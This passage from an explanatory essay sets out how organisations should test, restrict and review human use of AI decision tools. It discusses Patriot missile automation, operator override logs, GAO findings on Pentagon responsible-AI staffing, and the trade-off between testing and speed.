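An organisation should decide which uses to permit based on the results of a joint test. It can begin by listing the decisions that the tool may inform, in words specific enough to rule something out. "Support for intelligence analysis" would cover nearly anything. "Summarise shipping reports, but never serve as the only source for what a ship is carrying" would have ruled out the report on the Chinese ship. Under *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for AI in nursing, staff confirm a tool's purpose, its appropriate uses and the organisation's approval before they use it. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, where it suited the task, but nobody properly asked whether it suited Patriot too.

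Some approved uses become unsafe when conditions change, so the organisation also needs to say when operators must stop. The conditions for stopping should be ones an operator can observe, such as a broken communications link, a new version of the tool, or a manifest in a language that nobody tested. A rule for Patriot could have required approval for each shot once the coalition controlled the air, and permitted automatic fire when many missiles were arriving at once. Somebody must also have the job of noticing that conditions have changed, as the batteries in Iraq needed within days.

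Operators also need enough time to decide whether to refuse. If one person needs half an hour to check a target, checking the 1,000 or more targets that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran campaign would take at least 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A command can do much of this work before a campaign begins, bring in more people, or strike fewer targets. If it does none of these, its officers won't have time to find out when they should refuse, even if they are allowed to. Hawley says officials have treated "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to satisfy a rule requiring human control.

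Authority matters as much as time. A junior analyst who holds up a report for two hours needs to know that no superior will punish a reasonable delay, even if the report turns out to be true. Someone who reasonably follows the tool needs the same assurance. From a reprimand like the one the Army board recommended, people mostly learn to fear the most recent mistake.

An operator who rejects the tool's answer must be able to reach one without it. Guidance from the University of York recommends that clinicians have the training and clinical exposure to maintain their skills, and that they be taught about AI's limits. The endoscopists who found fewer growths after AI arrived show why skills need maintaining. Patriot operators had a related problem, because Army personnel practices moved them on before they became fully proficient.

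Hawley wants training to use "tough cases" instead of rote drills, because a crew that has only rehearsed routines is as brittle as the software. Operators can safely practise without the tool on old cases with known answers, because no patient or crew goes without its help. If operators' unaided scores fall, the organisation should stop counting those operators as a check on the tool.

Finally, someone has to review what operators do with the tool's advice, including the cases where they overrode it. Suppose a log of 500 recommendations looks like this:

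| | Operator followed | Operator overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Tool was right | 450 | 20 |
| Tool was wrong | 24 | 6 |

A manager who investigates only accidents will see the 24 and tell operators to be more sceptical, while one who looks only at overrides will see that 20 of the 26 were mistakes and tell them to trust the tool. With the harm values from the earlier ship example, the operators were right to override as they did, even though most of their overrides were mistakes. The six good overrides prevented 6,000 units of harm (1,000 each), and the 20 bad ones caused 4,000 (200 each).

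Such a log must also record the outcomes for reports that operators rejected, so the organisation may have to follow up a sample of them, for example by having someone inspect the ship at its next port.

### Who does this work at the Pentagon?

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states now support it. Provision G asks states to train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, including commanders who may never use the tool themselves. Both groups should understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

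The declaration is not legally binding and does not define how much understanding is sufficient. Hours of training are a poor measure, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. A better measure would be a joint test, in which a command could require its officers to catch, say, 80% of the errors planted in the tool's output while still accepting 90% of its correct reports. Such a test would not have helped the officers in the case of the Chinese ship, who did not know that a chatbot was involved.

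Training and testing also need staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the US Defense Department applies its policy of "responsible AI". The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance and training on the policy, while the armed services and agencies apply it. In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, so it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. A strategy issued in January 2026 made speed the priority and set new timelines for development.

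GAO found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office had problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it define the roles and meeting schedule of its forum on responsible AI and act on its workforce needs. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found only three of the ten authorised posts for this work filled in February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts unfinished in April. The forum did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

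Three people cannot run joint tests for 378 uses of AI, nor are they supposed to, because the services do most of the work. A well-run unit may train its operators thoroughly regardless of what headquarters does. But a unit that wants advice on designing such a test has few people to ask. Six of the ten parts of the department GAO surveyed said sharing resources and good practice would help them.

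GAO also asked officials about ten AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports their answers. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after it went into use. Four said the requirements for their project did not match the department's principles. Six had identified risks in using their project in the field, which may be a good sign, since every such tool carries some. The other four may have looked less carefully, or their projects may have been at an early stage, as some of the ten were.

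These answers cover fewer than 3% of the department's uses of AI, and none of the figures shows how many operators or commanders have had the training in provision G. But the figures suggest that the department is adding tools faster than it is adding people who could find out how crews use them.

### The case for moving faster

Supporters of rapid adoption would say that an organisation can also kill people by waiting. Breast screening offers good evidence for this. If a health service could match the results of the Swedish trial, another year of preparation would mean finding about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened that year. Some women might die as a result, although the trial did not measure deaths.

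For military systems, the strongest support comes from Hawley, because he is a critic of how the Army used Patriot. He accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once needs a high level of automation. People who insist on approving each shot could lose the battle, and he considers too little trust a failure as well as too much. GAO also notes that America's adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. An army that takes two years to approve a tool may face an enemy that adopted its own much sooner.

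An organisation can judge whether a test is worth the delay with the same kind of sum it would use for a check on a single report. Suppose a tool would save two lives a month and a joint test would take three months, so waiting would lose six lives. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the tool has a flaw that would kill 100 people before anyone found it, and that the test would reveal such a flaw 70% of the time. The test would then save an expected seven lives, one more than the delay would lose. If the chance of such a flaw is only 5%, the test would save an expected 3.5 lives, and the organisation should adopt the tool at once. If the test takes only one month, the delay would lose two lives, and the test is worth running in both cases.

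So supporters of speed have a good argument against slow tests but a weaker one against testing itself. The Swedish trial was a joint test of radiologists and AI reading scans together, and it is the reason a hospital can now adopt such a system with some confidence. The Pentagon has long made a similar argument for its own policy, which it introduced partly to speed up adoption by giving users reason to trust the tools. GAO repeats this reasoning, but its summary of the findings gives no measurement that shows it is true.

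An organisation in a hurry can also begin by using the tool for the decisions that are easiest to reverse. A chatbot that suggests which ships to photograph first can go into use within weeks, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a flight. The organisation needs much stronger evidence that the same chatbot is reliable before a commander boards a ship because of its output. A missile-defence crew cannot start with easy decisions once missiles are in the air, so its commanders have to test the automatic mode in peacetime and decide in advance when to switch it on and off.
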